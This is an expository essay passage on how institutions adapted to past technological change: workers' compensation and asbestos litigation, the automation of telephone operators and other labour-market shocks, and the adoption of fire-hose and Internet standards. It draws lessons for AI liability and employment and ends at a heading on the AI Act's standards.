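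Courts also struck down some of the first laws, including Maryland's 1902 and Montana's 1909 schemes for miners. In 1910 New York made compensation compulsory in especially dangerous jobs. In March 1911 the state's highest court held, in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway*, that making employers pay regardless of fault took their property without due process of law.

Other states got round the decision within weeks, as Fishback and Kantor (2000) recount in *The Political Process of Adopting Workers' Compensation*. These states let employers choose whether to join, but took all three defences away from any employer who stayed out. In New Jersey, 90% to 95% of employers joined. New York had also passed a voluntary law, but it lacked this penalty and required the employer and each worker to file a written agreement with the county clerk. By July 1913 one firm had joined, and 38 of its 440 employees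 had signed. New York then amended its constitution and passed a new compulsory law.

Nine states passed general compensation laws in 1911, and by 1920 the legislatures of 43 of the 48 states had done so. Missouri's legislature passed one in 1919, but no law took effect there until voters approved a later version in 1926. Mississippi had no law until 1948.

Most of the arguments were about details. In Ohio, unions wanted injured workers to be free to choose between the scheduled payment and a lawsuit. Employers objected that workers with weak cases would take the payment and those with strong cases would still sue. The governor threatened to veto the unions' bill. Under the compromise, a worker whose employer joined the state insurance fund could sue only if the employer had broken a law on machine guards or caused the injury wilfully. In Minnesota, similar disputes delayed the law by two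 years, even though employers, unions and lawyers had agreed on the principle in 1909.

Illinois at first had its courts administer the new law, then gave the work to a commission in 1913. Most states also chose a commission. Commission officials still had to decide whether an accident had happened at work, how much the worker had earned and how badly he was hurt, but not whose fault it was. The payment depended largely on the wage and the injury.

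In the states with good records, families received on average nearly all the compensation the law specified. Mary Conyngton, a researcher at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, surveyed the families of workers killed in Ohio and Connecticut in 1915. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) compares her figures with the two statutes and finds that the average family received 98.8% of the specified amount in Ohio and 99.9% in Connecticut. In Ohio 2.9% of families received nothing, and in Connecticut 9.4%. Both states had commissions, however, and families may have done worse where they had to go to court to enforce the schedule.

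### What workers gained and who paid

New Jersey's law of 1911 became a model for many others. The family of a worker who died received 45% of his wage for up to 300 weeks, with a minimum of $5 and a maximum of $10 a week, plus $100 for the funeral. The family of a man earning the national average wage of $14.83 a week would have received $6.67 a week. Discounted at 5% interest, the weekly payments and funeral money were worth $1,840 in total, which was about two and a half years' earnings and far less than the wages the family had lost.

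Fishback and Kantor compared payments before and after the change in several ways:

| What they compared | Negligence | Workers' compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Average for a death, counting families who got nothing | About half a year's earnings | About 2 to 8 years' earnings, depending on the state |
| Benefits per $100 of payroll, Wisconsin, 1906 and 1913 | $0.245 | $0.82 |
| Benefits per $100 of payroll, Stonega, 1916–18 and 1919–23 | $0.97 | $1.70 |

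The two Wisconsin surveys covered different industries, but payments rose in 22 of the 23 industries that Fishback and Kantor could match. Across all types of injury, they estimate that payments rose by 75% to 200%.

Many workers paid for workers' compensation through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor used wage records from different states and years to estimate how pay changed as expected benefits rose, allowing for product prices, skill and other influences. In coal mining, hourly pay fell by about 1.7 cents for every extra cent of expected benefit. Insuring one cent of benefit cost an employer roughly 1.67 cents, so coal companies seem to have passed on the whole cost. In lumber, pay fell by 0.7 to 1.0 cents. In the unionised building trades, it did not fall. Unions seem to have protected coal miners too, but that result depends on the years and the form of equation used.

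Even workers who paid the full cost of workers' compensation may have been better off, because it gave them insurance that nobody would sell them before. Families in states that had it saved much less in case of an accident and could spend more.

The effect on safety was mixed, with fatal accident rates falling in manufacturing and rising in coal mining. Employers had more reason to prevent accidents because they paid for more of them, but workers had slightly less reason to be careful. It is also unclear whether the system as a whole became cheaper to run, since it handled many more claims. But the premium figures suggest that more of each dollar reached workers. If $1.67 of premium bought $1 of benefits, workers received about 60 cents of each dollar, compared with 25 to 40 cents before.

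Workers' compensation took about 26 years to arrive, from the union campaigns of the mid-1880s to the laws of 1911. In exchange, workers gave up the right to sue a negligent employer for their full loss. Most of the laws excluded farm workers and domestic servants, and many exempted the smallest employers.

### Corrupted courts or a common interest in certainty

Glaeser and Shleifer explain the change as part of a wider move from courts to regulators between 1887 and 1917. They argue that as firms grew, they gained more from subverting the courts. By subversion they mean bribery and intimidation, but also legal tactics such as delay and hiring better lawyers. Their model works as follows:

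1. A firm can pay for a precaution that makes an accident less likely. It will do so only if the penalty it expects for going without costs more.
2. Under strict liability, the firm pays for every accident, careful or not. The precaution therefore saves it money only by preventing some accidents, and the penalty for each one has to be very large.
3. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing, so a smaller penalty is enough.
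4. An inspector can fine the firm for lacking the precaution before any accident happens. Because inspectors catch a missing precaution more often than an accident occurs, the fine can be smaller still.
5. The firm can instead pay a fixed amount to subvert whoever enforces the law. It does this whenever the penalty is larger than that amount.
6. The penalties needed grow with the size of the firm, but the cost of subversion does not.

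Suppose the precaution costs a small firm $1,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. If the precaution is missing, an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing. Subverting the law costs $25,000.

| | Small firm | Firm five times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Smallest penalty that works under strict liability | $20,000 | $100,000 |
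| Smallest penalty that works under negligence | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Smallest fine that works with inspection | $2,000 | $10,000 |

All three systems work for the small firm. The larger firm would rather pay $25,000 to escape either kind of liability, but it would still obey the inspector. If it grew to fifteen times the original size, the necessary fine would be $30,000 and inspection would fail too. Inspection also forces the precaution on firms that do not need it.

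This is a good argument for boiler inspection, but it fits workers' compensation less well. A compensation board makes the employer pay for every accident without checking for precautions, which in the model is strict liability, the system most open to subversion. Fishback (2006), in *The Irony of Reform*, suggests how the argument might still apply. Under compensation, most disputes were about the size of a wage or the extent of an injury, and the worker received at most two-thirds of lost earnings. An employer therefore had less to gain from corrupting any one decision than when a court had to award everything or nothing.

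Fishback and Kantor found little or no documented evidence that bribery of judges and juries was a serious problem in injury cases. Fishback also searched the *New York Times* index for 1900 to 1910 and found seven cases in which judges faced charges of bribery or corruption, only two of which could have involved workplaces. A newspaper index would miss successful bribes, so this is weak evidence that they were rare. The evidence of delay and of frightened witnesses is much better.

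Fishback and Kantor argue that the laws passed because employers, workers and insurers all expected to gain. Employers wanted predictable costs and could pass much of the expense on to workers through lower wages. Workers wanted insurance they could not buy. Insurers wanted customers, and workers' compensation premiums rose from nothing in 1911 to $114 million in 1920, nearly three times the estimated fall in liability premiums. Insurers opposed the laws mainly where a state planned to sell the insurance itself.

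The timing favours this explanation, because states adopted compensation sooner where employers were losing their legal protection. If large firms had controlled the courts, they should have wanted to keep injury claims there. Of the states that adopted compensation before 1913, 64% already had laws limiting employers' defences, compared with 25% of those that adopted it after 1916. With other influences held constant, such a law raised the chance that a state would adopt compensation in any given year by 7.9 percentage points. States where more people worked in large factories also tended to adopt it earlier, which both theories would predict. But the National Association of Manufacturers endorsed compensation in 1911, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that big employers were content with the courts.

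Shleifer (2010) later argued more broadly, in *Efficient Regulation*, that regulation spreads where courts cannot settle disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially. That claim is easier to reconcile with this evidence. American courts around 1910 were clearly neither cheap nor predictable, and that was enough to turn even employers against them.

### Asbestos returns to the courts

Workers' compensation was designed for accidents, which have a date, a place and usually one employer, but asbestos disease has none of these. Builders, shipyards and factories used asbestos widely until the early 1970s because it resists fire. Breathing in the fibres can scar the lungs or cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, typically decades later. By then a worker may have had several employers, some of which may no longer exist.

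The first compensation laws generally did not cover disease. According to an overview by Fishback, California began to add it in 1915, 23 states covered at least some occupational diseases by 1939, and all but two did by July 1953. But many of these laws set deadlines that ran from the last exposure, so a worker could lose the right to claim before he felt ill. Even a successful claim paid only the scheduled amount.

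Compensation laws stopped workers from suing their employers, but not from suing the companies that made the asbestos their employers bought. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against several manufacturers for failing to warn Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker who had died before the trial, about the danger. The ruling gave thousands of other workers a reason to sue. Under the newer law of product liability, a manufacturer could owe damages for selling a dangerous product without a warning, and an injured worker could seek compensation for his full loss.

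About 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, according to *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), a study from the research institute RAND. Defendants and insurers had spent more than $70 billion, or roughly $96,000 per claimant. Of each dollar, 42 cents went to claimants, 31 cents to defence costs, and 27 cents to the claimants' lawyers and related costs. The average claimant therefore received about $40,000. The 58% that did not reach claimants was similar to the 40% to 60% that went to lawyers, courts and insurers in workplace accident cases before workers' compensation.

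Asbestos claims rose sharply through the 1990s. Mesothelioma claims nearly doubled between 1994 and 2002, but 90% of new claims came from people without cancer, and some evidence suggests that most of these people could still carry out daily activities. They had good reason to claim early, because they faced filing deadlines and defendants were going bankrupt. Their claims used up money that people who later became seriously ill would need.

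Courts coped by giving up most of the individual judgment that justified a lawsuit. As Carroll and colleagues describe, lawyers settled most cases for a flat fee, and some trials combined as many as 100 claims, with similar awards for everyone. The result resembled a compensation schedule, except that private lawyers had negotiated it and more than half the money still went on the process. By 2002 claimants had named at least 8,400 companies and other organisations, many of which had never made asbestos. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company little reason to be careful if it expects to pay regardless of what it did.

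### Class settlements and trusts

In 1993 twenty companies tried to formalize this improvised system. They agreed with a group of claimants' lawyers on a settlement that would pay set ranges for each disease and bind people who had not yet sued, including many who were not yet ill. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). People who were already sick wanted generous payments at once, while people who might become sick wanted the money to last, and the same representatives could not properly speak for both.

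Two years later, in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard*, the court rejected a $1.5 billion settlement with a single manufacturer. The lawyers had defended it as a fair division of a limited fund, but they had not shown that the fund was limited, and Fibreboard would have kept almost all of its own wealth. Justice Souter wrote that the mass of asbestos cases "defies customary judicial administration and calls for national legislation". Congress never passed any, although Carroll and colleagues count at least 15 failed reform bills by 2005. A plan for a $140 billion national fund stalled in the Senate in 2006.

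Bankruptcy let companies resolve present and future asbestos claims together, which the class settlements could not do. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and a trust for its victims opened in 1988. Congress wrote a version of this arrangement into bankruptcy law in 1994. Under that law, the company puts money and shares into a trust, and the court sends all these claims there so the company can carry on without them. By mid-2004, at least 73 companies that had faced large numbers of asbestos claims had filed for bankruptcy.

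A trust sets a value for each disease and pays only a percentage of it, so that some money remains for later victims. The Manville trust soon ran short. From 1995 it paid 10% of a claim's value, and in 2001 it cut this to 5%. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed asbestos trusts in 2011, about 60 of them had paid roughly $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims. One person can claim from several trusts, so there were more claims than claimants.

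The trusts still pay claims, and people still sue companies that have stayed solvent. Companies still try to use bankruptcy to end such lawsuits. In March 2025 a judge in Texas rejected Johnson & Johnson's third attempt to do so. The company faced claims that its talc products had caused cancer, many of which alleged that the talc contained asbestos. More than fifty years after Borel's case, no single remedy covers everyone with an asbestos disease. By the test of whether an institution still does its job, the courts broke, because companies escaped through bankruptcy and many victims received a small fraction of what their claims were worth.

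Workers' compensation would easily cover some injuries from AI. If an AI-controlled robot crushes a warehouse worker's hand, it pays for the injury without anyone having to determine whether the model, the robot or the worker was at fault. This lets a compensation board handle many more claims than a court can, even if software writes the claim forms. Harm from a chatbot's medical advice or a faulty credit decision is more like harm from asbestos, because the victim may notice it late and struggle to show which company's system caused it. A legislature could set fixed payments for such harms too, but it would first have to decide what counts as an injury and who pays into the fund. Congress could not settle who should pay for asbestos injuries, even though doctors knew what caused the disease.

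## Telephone operators: how a labour market adjusted to automation

Unlike workers' compensation, a labour market can begin adjusting to a new machine before state legislatures act, because each employer decides whom to hire and what to pay. Between 1920 and 1940, American telephone companies installed switching equipment city by city, replacing most of the women who connected local calls. Economists have since traced what happened to those women and to the younger women who might have become operators.

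### How a labour market absorbs a machine

When a machine takes over a task, employers advertise fewer jobs doing that task and offer less pay for them. Some workers leave for other occupations, and young people train for something else. Other employers can then fill vacancies more easily, so they hire more people or find new kinds of work for them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the loss of old work *displacement* and the growth of new work *reinstatement*. Employment recovers if reinstatement matches displacement, but that could take a year or several decades.

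Wages and vacancies can change within weeks, but workers take longer to adjust. Retraining for a skilled job can take years, and moving to a town with more work may mean leaving a family and a house behind. Replacing one generation with the next is slower still. Suppose careers last 40 years and an occupation's workers are spread evenly across ages. If the occupation hired nobody and lost people only through retirement, it would shrink by 2.5% of its original size each year and take 20 years to halve.

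### From switchboard to dial

An operator connected a call by plugging a wire into the socket for the line the caller wanted. An exchange with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, or about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and 50 million for 10,000. As cities grew, calls passed through more operators and each call cost more. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began recommending mechanical switching for large cities in 1917. The new equipment let the caller turn a dial that sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of switches to complete the circuit.

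*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studied how the automation of telephone operators' work affected the labour market. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. Many more had held the job at some point, because up to 40% of operators left each year. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, so the study mostly concerns white women.

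About 32% of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last manual exchange didn't close until 1978. The change was much more abrupt in any one city, where the company prepared for two or three years and then switched the lines over in a few minutes.

These different dates made the study possible. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore estimate

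effect of dial = change in cities that switched − change in similar cities that had not

They found the dates in AT&T's archives and in more than 26,000 newspaper pages, then combined them with complete census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample has about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940. Larger cities switched sooner, so the comparison adjusts for city size. Before the switch, employment, marriage and schooling were changing at similar rates in the cities that switched and those that didn't.

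### Young women found other work

After a city automated its telephone exchanges, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. Yet the estimated change in the employment rate of all young women was only +0.03 percentage points, from an average of about 40%, even though the lost operator jobs equalled 0.66% of the city's young women.

The estimate has a standard error of 0.43 points, so by the usual statistical standard the data can't quite exclude a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs. Growth in other occupations strengthens the case that the labour market adjusted. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.52 points and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.81.

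Restaurant work paid less, and women under 21 were the most likely to end up in it. Young women as a group lost about 1% of their pay, and those under 21 about 2%, judged by the usual pay of their occupations. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages within occupations, but a change of up to 10% could have gone undetected in their wage data.

New uses for office workers seem to explain much of the recovery. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Lower rates and faster calls can't explain the recovery, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after switching to dialling, and dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone.

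The adjustment also depended on the wider economy. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment among young women did fall after the switch. The adjustment was also weaker in manufacturing cities, where most of the jobs went to men.

### The operators who lost their jobs

Working operators are harder to follow, because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the website FamilySearch, where amateur genealogists had linked their female ancestors' records from before and after marriage. This let them trace about 27,000 operators between censuses ten years apart. They compared operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, in cities that switched and cities that did not.

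| Outcome ten years later | Effect of the switch to dial |
|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator, all ages | 8 to 9 percentage points less likely |
| Working at all, all ages | About 4 points less likely |
| Working at all, operators aged 26 or over at the start | About 7 points less likely |
| In a lower-paying occupation, among those still working | About 10 points more likely |
| Usual pay of her occupation, among those still working | About 5% lower |

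Most operators would have left within ten years anyway, so these averages understate the switch's effect on the women who wanted to stay. The pay figure uses the typical 1940 earnings for each woman's occupation, so it misses anyone who did the same kind of work for less. Older operators suffered most. They had put more years into the job and were more likely than other women to move away after their city switched.

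A 1933 report from the US Women's Bureau covers the first year in more detail. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 had gone back to the telephone company and 33 had found work in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less than before, even though telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them work.

### Handloom weavers and Chinese imports

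The power loom was much harder on British cotton weavers. Edward Baines, a journalist who wrote an 1835 history of the industry, counted 2,400 power looms in Britain in 1813 and 100,000 in 1833, a doubling about every four years. Handloom weavers, who worked at home, earned over 20 shillings a week in about 1805 but only around six by the early 1830s. Cheaper food offset part of this loss, and much of the fall in pay came before 1820, when power looms were still rare. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers kept arriving even as pay fell. The statistician George Henry Wood estimated that about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers remained in 1830, but only 43,000 in 1850. The new factories mainly hired women and adolescents to run the looms, so older men had few ways to leave the trade. Parliament refused to set a minimum wage for the weavers.

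American factory towns faced a similar loss when Chinese imports grew. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015, according to Autor, Dorn and Hanson's *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021). They compared local labour markets that made the same goods as China with those that did not. Between 2000 and 2019, import competition cut the share of people with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points. Overall employment fell by 86% as much, so other jobs made up for little of the loss. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and adults under 40, and government payments replaced little of the lost income. Import growth had levelled off by about 2010, but the damage was still visible in 2019.

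*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which uses records of individual workers, revises part of this account. It found that the affected places regained all their lost jobs after 2010, but the workers who had been there at the start, on average, did not recover. Many of the new jobs were in shops, restaurants, schools and clinics, often at lower pay. According to the working-paper version, the people who filled them were mostly too young to work when the imports arrived. The employment rate stayed low because the former factory workers remained in town, many of them without jobs. These places therefore adjusted much as the labour market for telephone operators did, through new entrants, but far more slowly.

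| | Telephone operators | Handloom weavers | Places exposed to Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow step | Experienced operators changing occupation | Older men leaving the trade | Factory workers moving or changing industry |
| Growth of the load | From almost no AT&T telephones on dial in the late 1910s to 60% in 1940 | Power looms doubled about every four years | China's export share grew nearly sixfold in 24 years |
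| Time to adjust | Under ten years for entrants; displaced operators still worse off after ten | About 40 years, until few weavers were left | Over ten years for the number of jobs; not complete for workers by 2019 |
| Cost | Lost careers and lower-paid work | About 70% of weekly earnings, before allowing for cheaper food | Lower employment and lower lifetime earnings |

Cities that switched to dial overnight changed more suddenly than any weaving village or factory town, so speed alone can't explain the differences. Each switch removed only about 2% of young women's jobs in that city. Nationally, the number of operators in the telephone industry kept growing until 1930, then fell by 16% over the next decade. Weaving and factory work were concentrated in particular districts, so a family lost income at the same time as its neighbours and local shops.

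The supply of other jobs is the best-supported explanation, because it also accounts for differences within the two modern studies. Office work for women was growing quickly in the 1920s, and the switch to dial did more harm where the Depression had destroyed other jobs. Among the places exposed to Chinese imports, those with fewer college graduates and a narrower range of industries did worse.

### Entry-level work since 2023

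Recent figures suggest that AI may be doing something similar to office work. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published a report called *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises its findings. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

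Young workers seem to be losing the most. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed. New graduates make up 7% of hires at the largest technology companies, down from 15% before the pandemic, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire cited by CareerForce, a Minnesota state employment service.

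If AI is the cause, it has hurt new entrants, whereas automation in the telephone exchanges hurt experienced operators, while young women found other work. Experienced staff now mostly keep their jobs, but the people who would have joined them can't get hired. This could also hurt employers later, because people usually learn senior work by doing junior work first.

However, the evidence that AI is responsible is weak. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed, according to the report itself. The fall dates from April 2023, only five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. The decline in graduate hiring is measured from 2019, before any of this technology was in wide use.

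Employers also give a different account. In spring 2026 the Strada Institute for the Future of Work surveyed almost 1,500 executives and senior personnel managers for *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era*. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they had reduced it, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). But these figures count employers rather than jobs, so deep cuts at a few large firms could outweigh single extra hires at many small ones. Growing firms may also be more likely to try AI.

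Even the pattern of missing hires is weak evidence about the cause. White-collar employment has fallen by about 2% in three and a half years, or 0.6% a year. Far more workers than that retire or change jobs each year, so employers could make the whole reduction by not replacing some of them, whether they were reacting to AI or to interest rates.

Other jobs may be available to some of the people affected. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) describes another Burning Glass analysis, which suggests that workers without degrees may have their best job market in years. In that analysis, the gap between their unemployment rate and that of graduates had also narrowed, though this could be simply because graduates were doing worse.

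Reaching the better-paid jobs would take longer. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations in the next decade. Only about one in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, and many are in healthcare, construction and management. A woman who could not become an operator in 1925 could learn to type instead, but an office worker who wants to become a nurse today needs years of training and a licence.

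### Why faster change costs more

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, 10% of whom leave each year for their own reasons, and a new technology eventually removes half the jobs. The number of people who have to be dismissed depends on how quickly the jobs go:

| Time over which 50,000 jobs disappear | Workers dismissed | New workers hired meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 | 27,500 |
| 5 years | 10,000 | 0 |
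| 2 years | 32,500 | 0 |
| 1 year | 40,000 | 0 |

The same number of jobs disappears in every row. When the change takes ten years, all the losses fall on people who would otherwise have joined the occupation, and they can still choose to train for something else. When it takes one or two years, most of the losses fall on people who have already built their careers in the occupation. These people also all look for work at the same time, so they compete for the vacancies other employers can create that year.

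The table probably understates how many dismissals a fast change would cause, because people hold on to their jobs when there are few others to move to. If only 5% left each year, even the ten-year change would lead to dismissals. This is one reason to keep demand for workers high during a transition. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, wants the government to use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Evidence from the Depression cities suggests that demand matters, but it doesn't show that a government could create suitable jobs quickly enough.

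High turnover made the change to dial easier. If 40% of operators left every year, a company that stopped hiring permanent staff three years before a switch would have had 22% of them left when it happened (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). AT&T expected to need about 20% as many operators in large cities after the switch, so ordinary departures could have covered nearly all the reduction. Turnover did not protect everyone, because the women who stayed longest were those who most wanted to keep the job.

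Feigenbaum and Gross expected most modern automation to arrive more slowly than dial did, giving future workers more time to prepare. That is less certain now that AI developers release better models every few months. Job losses need not follow at the same pace. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could improve quickly at narrow research tasks without improving as much at the wider range of work that firms pay for. White-collar employment is falling by 0.6% a year, slowly enough for employers to avoid most dismissals by hiring less. If it began to fall faster than workers leave, experienced workers would lose their jobs too and would compete for work with the young people who could not get hired.

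## Fire hoses, the Internet and the EU AI Act: how technical standards get agreed

A technical standard is only useful if many organisations follow it, whereas an employer can change its wages or hiring without asking anyone. A standard can make products fit together, set a level of safety (as ASME's boiler code did), or give everyone the same name for something, such as a particular software flaw.

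### From proposal to use

Most formal standards go through five stages:

1. A company, a government or a national standards body proposes a standard, and a standards organisation decides whether to take it on.
2. A committee writes a draft. Its members are mostly engineers whose employers have a stake in the result.
3. The committee revises the draft until it reaches consensus, which normally means that no important group still has a serious objection. The organisation's members then vote.
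4. The organisation publishes the standard.
5. Manufacturers and buyers adopt it. They can usually choose whether to, unless a law or a contract requires it.

Publishing a standard doesn't change equipment already installed. Suppose hydrants last 50 years and a city buys only standard ones from now on. After ten years, about a fifth of its hydrants will be standard, and its fire crews will need fittings for both kinds. The city could replace them all at once, but that would cost more, and the city would gain little unless neighbouring cities did the same. People can therefore agree on a standard quickly and still take decades to put it into use.

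### Hoses that did not fit

On 7 February 1904 a fire broke out in Baltimore's business district. Engine companies from Washington arrived by train within a few hours, but their hoses would not screw onto Baltimore's hydrants because the threads were different. Some crews from other cities had the same problem. The fire burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* (Seck and Evans, 2004) explains that manufacturers had patented their own hydrant connections, which protected them from competition, and that the country had about 600 kinds of hose coupling. Since 57 engines did fight the fire, nobody knows how many more buildings would have survived if the threads had matched.

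Fire chiefs had known about the problem for three decades. The Bureau of Standards' *National Standard Hose Couplings and Fittings for Public Fire Service* (1914) traces the campaign for a standard back to a fire in Boston in 1872. In 1875 the chiefs' national association recommended a coupling with eight threads to the inch. Three years later it admitted that its members had not adopted this coupling, and proposed asking Congress to enforce its next choice. In 1879 it switched to six threads, which a committee thought less likely to clog with dirt, and in 1891 to seven and a half. The association had agreed on a standard three times before the Baltimore fire, but most cities had kept their existing equipment.

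In 1905 the National Fire Protection Association adopted seven and a half threads per inch for ordinary hose, and the main fire, water and insurance organisations approved it. Some engineers, including those at the Bureau, thought six threads would be stronger, but the committee gave up a little strength to make the standard easier to adopt. Most cities used seven, seven and a half or eight threads, and a worker with a simple cutting tool could convert many of these couplings. The committee estimated that more than 70% of the couplings known to be in use could be converted cheaply.

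A city could convert its hydrants quickly and cheaply. St. Louis changed more than 11,000 hydrant outlets at an average of $2.82 each, or about $31,000 in all. Springfield, Massachusetts, converted 1,350 hydrants in the winter of 1910–11, at 50 to 100 outlets a day. East St. Louis, which would need its larger neighbour's help in a big fire, soon converted too, and three towns next to Springfield also did.

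Yet by 1914 only 287 of the country's 8,000 cities and towns had standard couplings and hydrants, according to Seck and Evans. By 1917, 897 cities had agreed to adopt the standard but only 390 were using it. Getting each city to decide to convert was the slow step, and some decided only after a major fire of their own.

Even a city that had once converted could later have hydrants that did not fit standard hoses. The Bureau's 1914 list includes Oakland, California, among places that used the standard or could adapt to it. In 1991, when a fire in the Oakland hills killed 25 people, the city's hydrants had 3-inch outlets that did not fit the 2.5-inch hoses of crews from elsewhere. Oakland then replaced its hydrants.

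Seck and Evans found that a century after the Baltimore fire, 40 of the 48 largest American cities had the standard hose outlet on their hydrants, but only 18 had fully standard hydrants. The lower figure overstates the problem, because most of the other 22 cities with standard hose outlets differed only in the larger outlet that supplies a fire engine. New York still had eight-thread hose outlets. The Bureau had expected the city to resist because it owned so much eight-thread equipment. Engines that work across city boundaries now carry cheap adaptors, so cities have less reason to finish converting.

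### Two ways to connect computers

Computer networks had a similar problem in the 1970s. IBM and other manufacturers each had their own protocols, the rules that computers follow to exchange data, so customers often could not link machines from different makers. In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up a committee to write a common set of protocols, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Researchers funded by the US Defense Department were already working on the protocols that now run the Internet. Their successors formed the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 1986, and in the 1990s the IETF wrote down its procedure for making standards.

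| Stage | OSI | Internet protocols, under the IETF's 1990s rules |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | National standards bodies send delegations | Anyone can join as an individual |
| Starting | National bodies vote to open a project | Someone posts a draft, which expires after six months |
| Drafting | A group of experts writes the text | A working group revises the draft by email and at meetings |
| Agreeing | National bodies vote on a committee draft, then on a final one | The group's chair judges whether there is "rough consensus", without a formal vote |
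| Testing | Manufacturers build products, mostly after publication | Two independently written programs must work together before the draft can advance beyond the first level |

In 1984, the ISO committee published its overall design, which had seven layers of protocols. Telephone companies and computer makers wanted different things from the layers, and the committee often kept both sides' ideas. For example, the protocol that carried data reliably between two computers came in five classes. Two products could both follow the standard and still fail to work together, so governments and industry groups had to write further documents specifying which options to use.

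Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the first design for the Internet protocols in 1974. Teams at Stanford, University College London and the engineering firm BBN wrote separate programs based on it and tested them against each other. These tests changed the design. When researchers tried to send speech, they found that a listener would rather lose a fragment of sound than wait for the network to resend it. So in 1978 the designers separated the Internet Protocol (IP), which only passes packets of data along, from the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which checks that they have all arrived. They finalized the text in 1981, after four versions. On 1 January 1983 the Defense Department's research network, the ARPANET, switched to the new protocols.

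The number of computers on the Internet grew from 213 in August 1981 to about 1.3 million in January 1993, doubling roughly every 11 months. During this time many governments supported OSI. From August 1990 the United States required federal agencies to buy OSI products for new networks, but it dropped the requirement in 1995. OSI products had come late and were expensive. Since 1983, the Internet protocols had come with Berkeley's version of Unix, an operating system many universities used. By the time buyers could compare the two, the Internet protocols already worked and connected far more people.

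Testing the protocols in working programs helped because it revealed mistakes while they were still easy to fix. The IETF's rules also required it to drop any feature that nobody had made work in two separate programs. When two groups on an ISO committee favoured different options, the committee had no such test for deciding which to drop.

But the procedure only partly explains why the Internet protocols won. The ARPANET had only a few hundred computers in 1983, and the single funder that controlled it could cut off any site that missed the deadline. No fire chief had that power over 8,000 towns. The historian Andrew Russell has argued that OSI's openness hurt it, because companies with a lot to lose could join its committees and slow them down. Some OSI work survived. The certificates that web browsers use to check a site's identity follow a standard written for an OSI directory.

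### The Internet's own hydrants

The Internet later became as hard to convert as the hydrants. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol gives each address 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. By the early 1990s engineers could see that these would run out. The IETF took only a few years to agree on a successor, IPv6, and published its first specification in December 1995. IPv6 addresses have 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them.

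Replacement has taken more than thirty years. Google found that about 1% of its users connected over IPv6 at the start of 2013, and just under half in 2025. A computer with only a new address cannot exchange data directly with one that has only an old address, so companies that switched early still had to run both systems. Engineers also found a way for many devices in a home or office to share one old address. This eased the shortage and, like the firefighters' adaptors, made replacement much less urgent.

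Working code also did little to make the early protocols secure. The email standard of 1982 had no way to check that a message came from the sender it named, which later helped spammers and fraudsters. Networks also had no reliable way to check one another's claims about which addresses they could reach. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telecommunications company tried to block YouTube inside the country, but it mistakenly told the rest of the world to send it YouTube's traffic, and most users could not reach the site for about two hours. The IETF's test did not catch this kind of weakness, because two programs can work together perfectly even if an attacker can abuse both. Engineers have since written fixes for email and routing, but each network has to install them.

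### The standards behind the AI Act

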